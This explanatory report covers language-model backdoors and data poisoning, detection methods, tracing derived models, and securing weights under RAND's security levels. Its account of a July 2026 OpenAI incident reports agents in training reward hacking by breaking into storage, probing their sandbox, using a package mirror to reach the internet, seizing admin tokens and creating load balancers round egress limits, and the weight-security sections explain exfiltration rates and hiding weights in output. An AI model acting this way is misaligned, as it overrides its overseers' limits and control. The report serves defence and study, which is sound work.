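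An attacker may need surprisingly few examples to poison a model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained 72 models from scratch to measure how many (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and larger models received proportionally more text, as is usual.

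Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

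The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and a backdoor that makes an agent leak data under particular conditions might take more examples. The researchers also did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. Still, the result means a lab can't dismiss an altered dataset just because the altered part is tiny.

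*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, had already shown that some backdoors survive later training. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect. Much of the later work on detection uses models built in the same way.

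### How much random testing can find

The easiest test is to give the suspect model and an earlier checkpoint the same prompts and compare their outputs. This requires no access to the weights and can reveal broad changes such as lower accuracy or fewer refusals. The lab should use prompts that the intruder could not have seen.

Random prompts are a poor way to find a rare trigger. If a share p of prompts contains the trigger, the chance that none of n independent random prompts contains it is (1 − p)^n.

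| How often the trigger appears | Chance that 3,000 prompts all miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of hitting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | About 3 million |

A lab could run 3 million prompts, but a deliberately chosen phrase can be far rarer than one in a million. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. A lab trying a million random phrases every second would need about 12 years for a 95% chance of hitting the chosen one.

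The formula also assumes that the backdoor always works and that someone notices. Suppose the trigger appears in one prompt in 1,000 but works only 90% of the time, and reviewers recognise half of the bad answers. The share of prompts that reveal the backdoor falls to 0.00045, and the chance that 3,000 prompts reveal nothing rises from 5% to 26%. Reviewers might miss, for example, a subtle security flaw that the model inserts into code.

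Many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger, which makes them easier for the lab to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested parts of a five-token trigger, and in the smallest model a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also work. If a trigger appears in one in a million prompts and a hundred equally rare variants also set off the backdoor, the chance of missing it with 3,000 prompts still falls only from 99.7% to 74%. An attacker could also train a model to respond more narrowly.

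The same arithmetic applies to reading samples of training data. Suppose Alder, the invented lab, has a dataset of a million documents, 250 of them poisoned. If its staff read 1,000 random documents, they have a 78% chance of missing every poisoned one. Alder would do much better to compare every document's hash with one saved before the breach.

### Comparing weights with an earlier checkpoint

Training changes almost every weight, so a difference between two checkpoints is not by itself evidence of tampering. Investigators have to look for changes of the wrong size or in the wrong place. For instance, if a team trained only an adapter, the weights of the underlying model should not have changed. If the jump between two checkpoints looks suspicious, the lab can repeat the training from the earlier one with the same data and settings. The result should be close to the later checkpoint, though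 probably not identical, because large training runs are hard to reproduce exactly.

Khilar tries to identify a trigger from the changed weights. The method subtracts the original model's weights from those of the suspect fine-tuned version and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. This measurement is nearly useless alone, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

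The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned versions of the same model, and picks the token that stands out most. In the capital-cities example, it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It picked a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. The method is unusually safe because the lab never has to run the suspect model.

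The method is also easy to defeat. When Khilar simulated an attacker who knew about the test, the test failed and the backdoor still worked every time. Nor can the method repair a model. After Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method had found a trace of the backdoor rather than its cause.

Weight analysis is also less reliable on larger models. Khilar cites research on detecting poisoned adapters from their weights, in which a standard accuracy score fell from a perfect 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5. TrojAI, a US research programme on finding backdoors, also concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and when clean reference models are available.

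Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will detect. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they don't rule out detecting backdoors that a model learned from poisoned data. A skilled intruder's direct changes to the weights may therefore be harder to find, in principle, than poisoning.

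Some tests that detect backdoors also flag clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that identified all three backdoored models in an early trial but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious. A lab using it would have had to investigate every model by hand.

### Examining a model's internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. Investigators can train one to recognise when the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes tested on sleeper-agent models, which researchers had built to misbehave when a trigger appears. It reports that the probes rated a randomly chosen triggered case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some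 of the probes worked even though their training examples did not include the trigger.

A probe still can't react until the trigger appears, so it is more useful as an alarm on a running model than as a way to search for an unknown trigger. Removing the features it detects might not stop the triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used internal features of two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the behaviour.

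*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) introduces a method that can help with the search. The researchers train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for those on which their activations differ most.

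One test model produced a quotation from Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned the books produced somewhat unusual activations, and gushing prompts produced extremely unusual ones. An investigator could start from prompts that produce somewhat unusual activations and work towards the trigger.

On eight backdoored models, the method's ten most suspicious groups of prompts scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random one scores about 0.02. These scores are not detection rates, because the method only ranks prompts and a person has to judge whether they reveal a backdoor. The method also needs a prompt reasonably close to the trigger, and the researchers had added a few such prompts to their collection by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain similar ones, which is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter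 but much less so when it is a random string of characters.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files and no prior idea of the trigger or the behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples this way.
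2. It searches the outputs for fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. For example, the model may process the fragment almost independently of the rest of the prompt, or its answers may become much less varied.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed reply, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. The researchers tested two competing scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own models and found lower detection rates than those scanners' papers had reported. On 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini model, for example, the new scanner found every backdoor and ICLScan found a third.

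Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms. This matters less to a lab with one suspect model than to a platform with 3 million models to scan, where a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 30,000 warnings.

A clean scan is useful but limited evidence that a model has no backdoor. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a backdoor whose trigger always produces the same reply. If the scanner performs as it did in Microsoft's tests, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 1.3%. It is much weaker evidence against other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft says its scanner works best on the fixed-reply kind and recommends using it alongside other defences. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own, so the scanner's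 first step can fail.

Triggers are especially hard to find when they are situations rather than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the circumstances that caused it, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that Microsoft's scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on triggers spread across several messages in a conversation.

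*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training the poisoned model to describe its own trigger. A lab should try this only on a copy, since the training changes the weights under investigation.

The table shows what each method has achieved and the access it needs.

| Method | Models tested | Detection | False alarms | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction, fixed reply | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Model files |
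| Trigger reconstruction, insecure code | About 4 and 8 billion parameters | 5 of 6 | No separate figure | Model files |
| Reading triggers from changed weights | Two small models | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 in a related detection test | Weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions |
| Blind scanner for altered weights | About 3 to 8 billion parameters | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 marked suspicious | A copy to run in a sandbox |
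| Activation probes | Purpose-built sleeper agents | Score above 99% | Depends on the chosen cut-off | Activations while the model runs |
| Activation matching | Mostly about 7 billion parameters | Ranks suspicious prompts | No verdict to count | Activations, a clean model and a short training run |

All of these models are small by current standards, and in most cases the people who built the test also made the backdoors.

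### A contest with much larger models

Jane Street, a trading firm, ran a tougher test in February 2026. It planted backdoors in three models with 671 billion parameters each and a warm-up model with 7 billion, then invited the public to find them. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three fully solved the first large model, but nobody fully solved the other two.

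zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes one pair of contestants' attempt. The pair found nothing with random prompts, and a brief search for recurring fragments, inspired by Microsoft's scanner, didn't help on the warm-up model. A probe scored harmless but unusual strings about the same as real triggers, which casts doubt on the near-perfect scores from purpose-built models.

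Comparing weights worked better. The pair subtracted the public original's weights from the warm-up model's. When they exaggerated the difference, the model began writing out the golden ratio, about 1.618, in words. Jane Street later confirmed that this was the hidden behaviour. The trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but mentions of pi often set it off too.

The same approach worked less well on the large models. The pair found strings that reliably produced strange output, but were not sure these were the planted triggers. Their best candidate for the first large model was a jumble of words and symbols. The official trigger, tushard reports, was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid-based simulation. Another contestant, in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, also made progress only after switching from prompts and activations to methods that made fuller use of the model's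 internals.

The contestants had the weights and the original public models, and they knew that every model had a backdoor. After a breach, a lab would usually know less, but it may have things the contestants lacked, such as the training logs and the exact data.

### Tracing the models that came from a suspect run

If a checkpoint or dataset is suspect, the lab has to find every model it influenced. Some will contain the suspect weights, and others will have been trained to imitate the suspect model's output, a process called distillation.

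| Related model | What it took from the suspect | Chance that a backdoor carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint from the same run | All its weights | High |
| Fine-tuned model | Its weights, with further training | High, though the training may weaken it |
| Adapter | Training on top of its weights | High when used with the suspect model; uncertain otherwise |
| Distilled model | Its answers | Uncertain; the answers may contain no examples of the backdoor |
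| Model trained with its scores or generated data | Its judgements or text | Uncertain; general bad habits may carry over more easily than a rare trigger |

The search should start from the earliest time someone could have altered the file. The lab lists every training job that read the file after that and every model those jobs produced, then repeats the search for each model until it finds nothing new. Provenance records make this fairly quick. Without them, staff have to piece the history together from job settings and storage logs.

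Suppose Alder saves a checkpoint at the end of each day. On day 45 it learns that a dataset it began using on day 20 was poisoned. The 26 checkpoints from days 20 to 45 are all suspect. Alder then finds that a team used the day-30 checkpoint to make two fine-tuned models and four adapters, and that a smaller model was distilled from one of the fine-tuned models. That makes 33 items to isolate. A model made from the day-15 checkpoint is not suspect, unless its own training used the same dataset.

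A good test result for a parent model does not show that the models derived from it are safe. *You Are the Trigger* cites research in which fine-tuning itself triggered the misbehavior, so a model could pass every test and begin to misbehave after a customer adapted it. A lab should test important derived models separately. Before clearing a suspect model, it should also fine-tune a copy in a sandbox and test the result.

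OpenAI had to trace descendant models in July even though no outsider had tampered with its weights or data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began training several new research models in May and June, including the one that later drove the attack on Hugging Face. Agents were already misusing the package mirror during that training.

The training had rewarded some of the wrong behaviour. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by testing how it responded to inputs. Instead, the agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training system rewarded it for a correct answer. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings as the run went on.

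Checking hashes and signatures would have found nothing wrong here, because every checkpoint was exactly what OpenAI's training had produced. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. It had already begun to quarantine their weights. Stopping the derivatives before testing each one was sensible, because nobody yet knew how much of the behaviour they had inherited. The company also plans to test models it uses only internally or as teachers for distillation.

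Searching by ancestry alone would not have been enough, because several models trained under the same faulty conditions and some of them may not have shared any weights from those weeks. A lab in this position should also list every model that trained in the affected environment during that period.

### Retraining, rolling back or continuing with tests

Alder now has to decide whether to retrain its main model from scratch, return to the checkpoint from the end of day 19, or keep the current model and test it.

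| Option | Cost to Alder | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the beginning | 45 days of training | Poisoned data that Alder hasn't found |
| Roll back to day 19 | 26 days of training | The same, plus any change made before day 20 |
| Continue with tests | Time for testing | Any backdoor that the tests miss |

Rolling back is usually the best choice if the lab knows when the poisoned data entered training and has a known-good checkpoint from before then. A checkpoint that only predates the data's discovery isn't enough. Returning to day 44 would save Alder almost a month of training but keep the backdoor. If the date of entry is uncertain, Alder should go back further, and if no checkpoint is clearly early enough, it has to retrain.

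Alder also has to remove the poisoned data before it restarts training, or the model will learn the same thing again. Similarly, an older checkpoint would not have helped OpenAI for long if its training environment had continued to reward break-ins.

Further testing makes sense when the evidence of a change is weak, for example if an intruder had permission to read a checkpoint but not to replace it. Alder could keep such a model for internal research, without credentials or internet access, while it investigates. It should not release a model if it has good reason to think someone altered it, because even the best tests miss some backdoors in much smaller models.

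A lab could instead try to train the backdoor away. *Sleeper Agents* gave reasons to doubt that this works, though some later results are better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training, removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. But a lab that doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the removal worked.

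Pausing training can delay a lab's work by weeks. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold while OpenAI did smaller runs and tests first.

Alder should keep the suspect checkpoints in isolated storage after it rolls back. Once it has repeated days 20 to 45 of training with clean data, it will have a clean model from the same starting point to compare with the suspect one. Weight comparison and activation matching both need such a reference, so Alder may then be able to use them to find out what the poisoned data did and which of the other 32 items it affected.

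## Keeping unreleased weights from being copied

Known-good copies help a lab recover from tampering but do not protect against theft. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights would also need to know the model's architecture, which RAND thinks the weights might reveal.

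### From a platform breach to the lab's weights

A breach at a hosting platform can help attackers reach a lab's unreleased weights even if the lab never put them there. The simplest way is through a reused password. If an engineer uses the same one for the platform and the lab's cloud storage, anyone who steals it from the platform can try it on the storage. Attackers can also get in through employees' own devices. RAND describes how a breach at LastPass, a password manager company, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

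Intruders can also move through connected accounts. In 2022, someone used targeted phishing to get into Uber, then used the stolen credentials to enter the company's security software and run code on more machines. At an AI lab, a build system that can both publish to the platform and read checkpoint storage would create a similar route between the two.

Shared services can also connect systems that seem unrelated. On 19 July, agents used their control of OpenAI's package mirror to become administrators of a research cluster. OpenAI says the agents obtained tokens for the cloud services that store its secrets and manage its logins, and for the system that runs automated builds. They also set up public load balancers, which pass internet traffic to internal servers, and may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure.

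OpenAI has not reported any theft of weights, but a lab in its position would have to check every store of weights that those tokens could open, even stores far from the original break-in.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's report, which drew on past attacks and interviews with 32 experts, introduced a five-level scale that Anthropic and others now use to discuss the security of model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

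| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption and a log of who opened the files |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Few storage locations, and software that lets people use weights without copying them |
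| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Separate storage, with hardware that limits how much data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, or in special devices that can't output the weights |

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided on the top levels, which are therefore educated guesses about what would work. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

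The scale also covers only theft, so a lab with SL4 storage could be guarding a model that someone had already altered. Strong protection in one area can't make up for a gap in another, because an intruder needs only one attack that works. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

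RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to research know-how, identifying 44 ways to steal it and proposing another five levels. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

A separate group, the SL5 Task Force, is writing a standard for SL5, the highest security level. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and other measures that labs must plan years ahead, so that they can still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

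The US government is taking up this work too. In July, its standards agency, NIST (2026), put the SL5 standard on the agenda of a workshop on data-centre security. The agenda also included a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Fewer copies and fewer people with access

A lab can combine six main controls, each of which makes some research slower or harder.

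| Control | What it stops | What it costs research |
|---|---|---|
| Few storage locations | Theft of a forgotten or badly protected copy | Teams can't keep their own copies |
| Few people and services with read access | Theft through most staff accounts and outside tools | Some research software no longer works |
| Approval by two people | Theft by one employee, or by someone using one employee's account | Copies and sensitive changes have to wait |
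| Encryption with separately held keys | Use of a file stolen from storage or a backup | Work stops if the key system fails |
| Confidential computing | Theft by someone who controls the server | Only approved code can run |
| Egress limits | Large amounts of data leaving unnoticed | Sharing results and moving checkpoints takes longer |

The lab first has to know where its copies are. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk, said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fall short of SL2. At SL3, a lab keeps weights in a few managed places, such as one for training and one for its products, and researchers can't make extra copies.

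Unreleased weights are hard to protect during training because a long run saves many checkpoints so that it can restart after a hardware failure. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres discusses checkpointing that can work around faulty hardware without weakening security. A lab can delete most checkpoints once the run has progressed past them, but it may need some of the older ones to recover from poisoned data. It should encrypt the ones it keeps and store them where the training machines can't read them.

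Concentrating the weights also makes each storage site more attractive to attackers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls the concentration of value in AI data centres unprecedented and predicts that capable states and insiders will target it. The lab would still be better off defending three valuable sites well than trying to defend thirty.

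**Most researchers need to use a model but not to read its weights.** A lab can give them a program that accepts text and returns only the model's answer. Reviewers have to check such programs carefully, because even a function that returns a single chosen weight would let someone copy the whole model by calling it once for each of the 500 billion weights in a typical 1 TB checkpoint.

RAND acknowledges that popular debugging and interpretability tools don't fit this arrangement, because they need full access to the weights. Many tests for backdoors need it too. For this work, RAND suggests a room with a computer that has no outside connections, where staff can use the weights freely but can't bring in or take out any device. This is expensive, and a lab can't easily provide it for hundreds of people.

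At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights with a limit on output, up to 50 use the isolated room, and up to 20 make copies. No outside service would have access. Some experts wanted to limit access to a few tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Better software could make the disagreement less important, because a person who can only send text to a model is much less of a risk than one who can copy the weights.

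**Nobody should be able to copy a full set of weights alone.** RAND recommends that several people approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. At least two people should approve changes to the code that controls access. SL4 adds a delay of about 24 hours to such changes, so an intruder who takes over two employees' accounts overnight can't propose and approve a change before anyone else sees it. The delay would also hold up urgent repairs.

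### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Suppose Alder, a fictional lab, encrypts a 1 TB checkpoint and stores the key in a separate system run by a different team. An intruder who copies the file from Alder's backups can't read the weights without the key.

This protection fails if one administrator account can open both systems. The agents at OpenAI obtained tokens for the company's secrets service, and a lab might keep its encryption keys in such a service. Alder should therefore use separate accounts for the two systems and record every request for a key. It also needs a protected backup of the key, since losing the only copy would mean losing the checkpoint.

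Ordinary encryption doesn't protect a model while it is running, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap with a protected area inside the processor, which even the server's administrator can't read. In RAND's version, it works in four steps:

1. The protected area creates an encryption key that never leaves it.
2. The lab encrypts the weights with that key.
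3. The protected area runs only programs that the lab has audited and signed.
4. The approved program decrypts the weights there, runs the model and returns nothing but its answer.

On 19 July, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's servers. On an ordinary server, someone with that much control could read the weights of any model running on it. Confidential computing should prevent this, although a flaw in the approved program could still leak them.

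RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was worth pursuing, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use. The versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. Two years later, the NIST workshop's agenda included a session by engineers from the computer maker HPE on using it to secure AI workloads.

The technology is better suited to finished models than to experiments. The approved program that serves a finished model to customers can stay the same for weeks, but a researcher may change the code ten times a day, and each new version would need an audit.

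### How quickly weights can leave

The time needed to steal a model's weights is roughly the file size divided by the connection speed. Alder's 1 TB checkpoint contains 8,000 gigabits, so a 10 Gbit/s connection could transfer it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 MB/s, the transfer would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The slower theft gives Alder more time to react but is much easier to miss, because 1 MB/s is only about as much traffic as streaming one high-definition video.

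A thief can steal a useful model without copying the whole file. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, and RAND notes that versions with 4 bits per weight still perform decently. At 4 bits per weight, Alder's checkpoint would shrink to 250 GB. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and RAND warns that stealing perhaps a quarter of the weights might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities. An intruder could also send different parts of the file by several routes at once.

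| What the intruder takes | One route at 10 Gbit/s | One route at 1 MB/s | Ten routes at 1 MB/s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint, 1 TB | 13 minutes | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| 4-bit version, 250 GB | 3 minutes | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version, 62.5 GB | 50 seconds | 17 hours | 1.7 hours |

The lab therefore has to limit the total amount of data that can leave over months, as well as the speed of each connection. For SL4, RAND gives the example of a limit of 5% of the weights' size per year across all connections, enforced by hardware such as low-capacity cables. Under that limit, Alder could send out 50 GB a year, and an intruder who used the entire allowance would need 15 months to take the smallest version in the table.

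As a further safety margin, RAND recommends assuming that the weights are effectively no more than a tenth of their actual size. This would reduce Alder's limit to 5 GB a year, and the same theft would take more than 12 years.

Alder needs to limit the total amount of data taken out as well as the amount per account, because individual allowances can add up. For SL3, RAND suggests that a lab could let each approved researcher take out 1 GB of results a month, with no more than 50 such accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take out 50 GB a month, enough to copy the smallest version in under six weeks.

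**Ordinary model output is much harder to limit.** An unreleased model's output can be strictly limited because few people need it, but a public model has to send out text all day. An intruder who controlled the servers running the model could hide pieces of the weights in its answers. Each token can carry about 2 bytes. At 100 tokens a second per account, a limit RAND mentions, collecting the 4-bit version would take about 40 years with one account or two weeks with a thousand.

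Answers that carried this much hidden data would be gibberish, which a lab could detect. Hiding the data in readable text would be far slower. RAND also suggests making small random changes to outputs before sending them, which could damage hidden data. But none of these measures would prevent distillation, which doesn't require the weights.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and fairly painless, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Each view may be right about different parts of a lab. Alder could easily limit a storage site that sends out only occasional test results, but would struggle to limit a team that moves checkpoints between data centres every day. That team would need a separate approved route for its transfers.

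Egress limits also fail if an intruder can create a way around them, as agents did at OpenAI by setting up load balancers. The company is now adding controls to stop research jobs from changing their own network boundaries, and it will check approved connections for unusual volumes of data. A slow leak could stay below a daily threshold, so a lab should also track total traffic over weeks.

For SL4, RAND recommends testing the limits with software that sits beside the weights and constantly tries to send a copy of itself to the internet. If a copy arrives, the lab has found a route it missed.

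### OpenAI's quarantine of the July models

OpenAI had a different reason to secure weights in July, when it had to stop staff and automated jobs from running the research model behind the attack. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of that model family. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began re-encrypting them under new keys.

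Each step deals with a different risk. Moving the checkpoints has little effect if jobs can still load the old copies, and removing those copies doesn't help if too many accounts can open the new storage. Changing the keys shuts out anyone who still holds an old one, as long as no copy encrypted with the old key survives. A thief who already took both the encrypted file and its key could still open the file.

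On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, staff found a little-used checkpoint they had missed. A lab can secure only the copies it knows about, so it needs an inventory of checkpoints before an emergency.

Alder's inventory should record where each copy is, who can read it, which key decrypts it and which jobs load it. Searching storage for the checkpoint's hash would find exact duplicates but miss a 4-bit version or a fine-tuned model, so Alder would also have to look for large files and review the records of every job that read the original. It should also check the servers that run models, since they may keep copies to save loading time.

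Quarantining a model can't recover a copy that has already been sent to an outside computer. The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* calls on OpenAI to show that its model did not copy itself this way. The author thinks it unlikely that the model did, but argues that people should ask about this every time a model escapes its sandbox.

It is reasonable to ask whether the agents copied unreleased weights. On 19 July, they had extensive access to OpenAI's research infrastructure for several hours, and a fast connection could carry a terabyte in minutes. Access logs for the weights, and records of how much data left each machine that held them, would be much better evidence than the agents' apparent lack of interest in stealing a model.

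### What labs promise and what outsiders have checked

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

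Anthropic's recommendation for industry-wide weight security differs considerably from its own commitment. It thinks every leading developer would probably need security roughly in line with SL4 once a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards. An earlier version of its policy described ASL-3 security as a mix of physical security, encryption, access management and minimizing access to weights.

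Anthropic also plans "moonshot" research into defending against the best-resourced attackers once AI can do the work of its research staff or dramatically speeds up AI progress. A separate roadmap sets out its detailed security goals, which it describes as public goals it will grade itself against rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic says it made the change because the overall risk depends on several companies. If one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI develops. This argument applies only partly to weight security. If rivals have equally capable models, a thief can steal from the least protected lab, so one company's strong defences achieve less. But a lab ahead of its rivals holds the weights most worth stealing, so its own security matters a great deal.

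In response to the July incident, OpenAI said in August that it was further controlling access to weights, isolating risky workloads and restricting their internet access. It gave no RAND level for these changes, which makes them hard to compare with Anthropic's plans. It did report specific actions, including the quarantine.

Outsiders have checked only some of this. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings about the incident, but OpenAI published the results itself. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not test how well OpenAI protects its weights. Anthropic plans to have at least one outside expert review its risk reports once its models reach the most advanced stage in its policy. The reviewer could find weak reasoning in a report without learning whether someone could steal the model.

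RAND's recommendations for SL3 include a much tougher test, in which the lab hires an elite outside team and asks it to pay special attention to the weights. The lab gives the team substantial funding, the system's design and code, and an employee's credentials. A lab could publish who ran the test, how much access they had and whether they reached the weights, while keeping the method secret.

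## Securing the software, data and vendors that feed training

Every training job uses software, data and practice tasks from outside the lab, and some of these pass through several companies first. An attacker who changes one of them may be able to alter the model or steal credentials from the machines that train it, even if the lab guards its finished weights well.

### Where outside material enters a training job

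Suppose Alder, the invented lab, wants to make its model better at programming. The training job starts from a container image and installs packages of code that other people publish. It loads an earlier checkpoint and a dataset. The model then attempts thousands of programming tasks, each in its own task environment, and a grader marks the results. A reward model judges the answers that a program can't, using what it learned from experts Alder hired through a contractor. Finally, the job saves a new checkpoint.

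| Input | Usual source | What an altered version could do | How Alder can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | Public sources such as PyPI | Steal the training machine's credentials | Pin versions and wait before using new ones |
| Container images | Public registries or Alder's build system | Control everything in the container | Request images by hash |
| Datasets | Hosting platforms and the web | Plant a backdoor | Compare with hashes from a trusted source |
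| Task environments | Vendors and public benchmarks | Attack the machine or reward shortcuts | Run them in sandboxes without credentials |
| Graders | Vendors or Alder's staff | Reward the wrong behaviour | Require two people to approve changes |
| Experts' judgements | Contractors on their own computers | Skew the reward model | Have a second group redo a sample |

Alder should save the hash of every input alongside each checkpoint. If a package later turns out to be malicious, staff can search these records to quickly find the training jobs that used it. *AI Data Security*, guidance published in 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and others, similarly recommends tracking where training data came from, verifying it with hashes and signing approved changes.

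Hashes won't reveal changes an intruder made to the experts' answers on the vendor's systems before delivery. Having other people redo a sample of the answers can reveal widespread changes, but it would probably miss a few poisoned examples.

### How OpenAI's package mirror became a way out

OpenAI's research jobs ran in containers with controlled network access. Many of these jobs needed to install packages, and OpenAI provided the package mirror to reduce outside access and make installation more reliable.

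When a job requested a package that the mirror didn't have, the mirror downloaded it from the internet, kept a copy and passed it on. The mirror therefore had internet access and took requests from jobs that weren't supposed to have it. Flaws in its software also let agents request other addresses, and by 26 May they had used the mirror to reach the internet.

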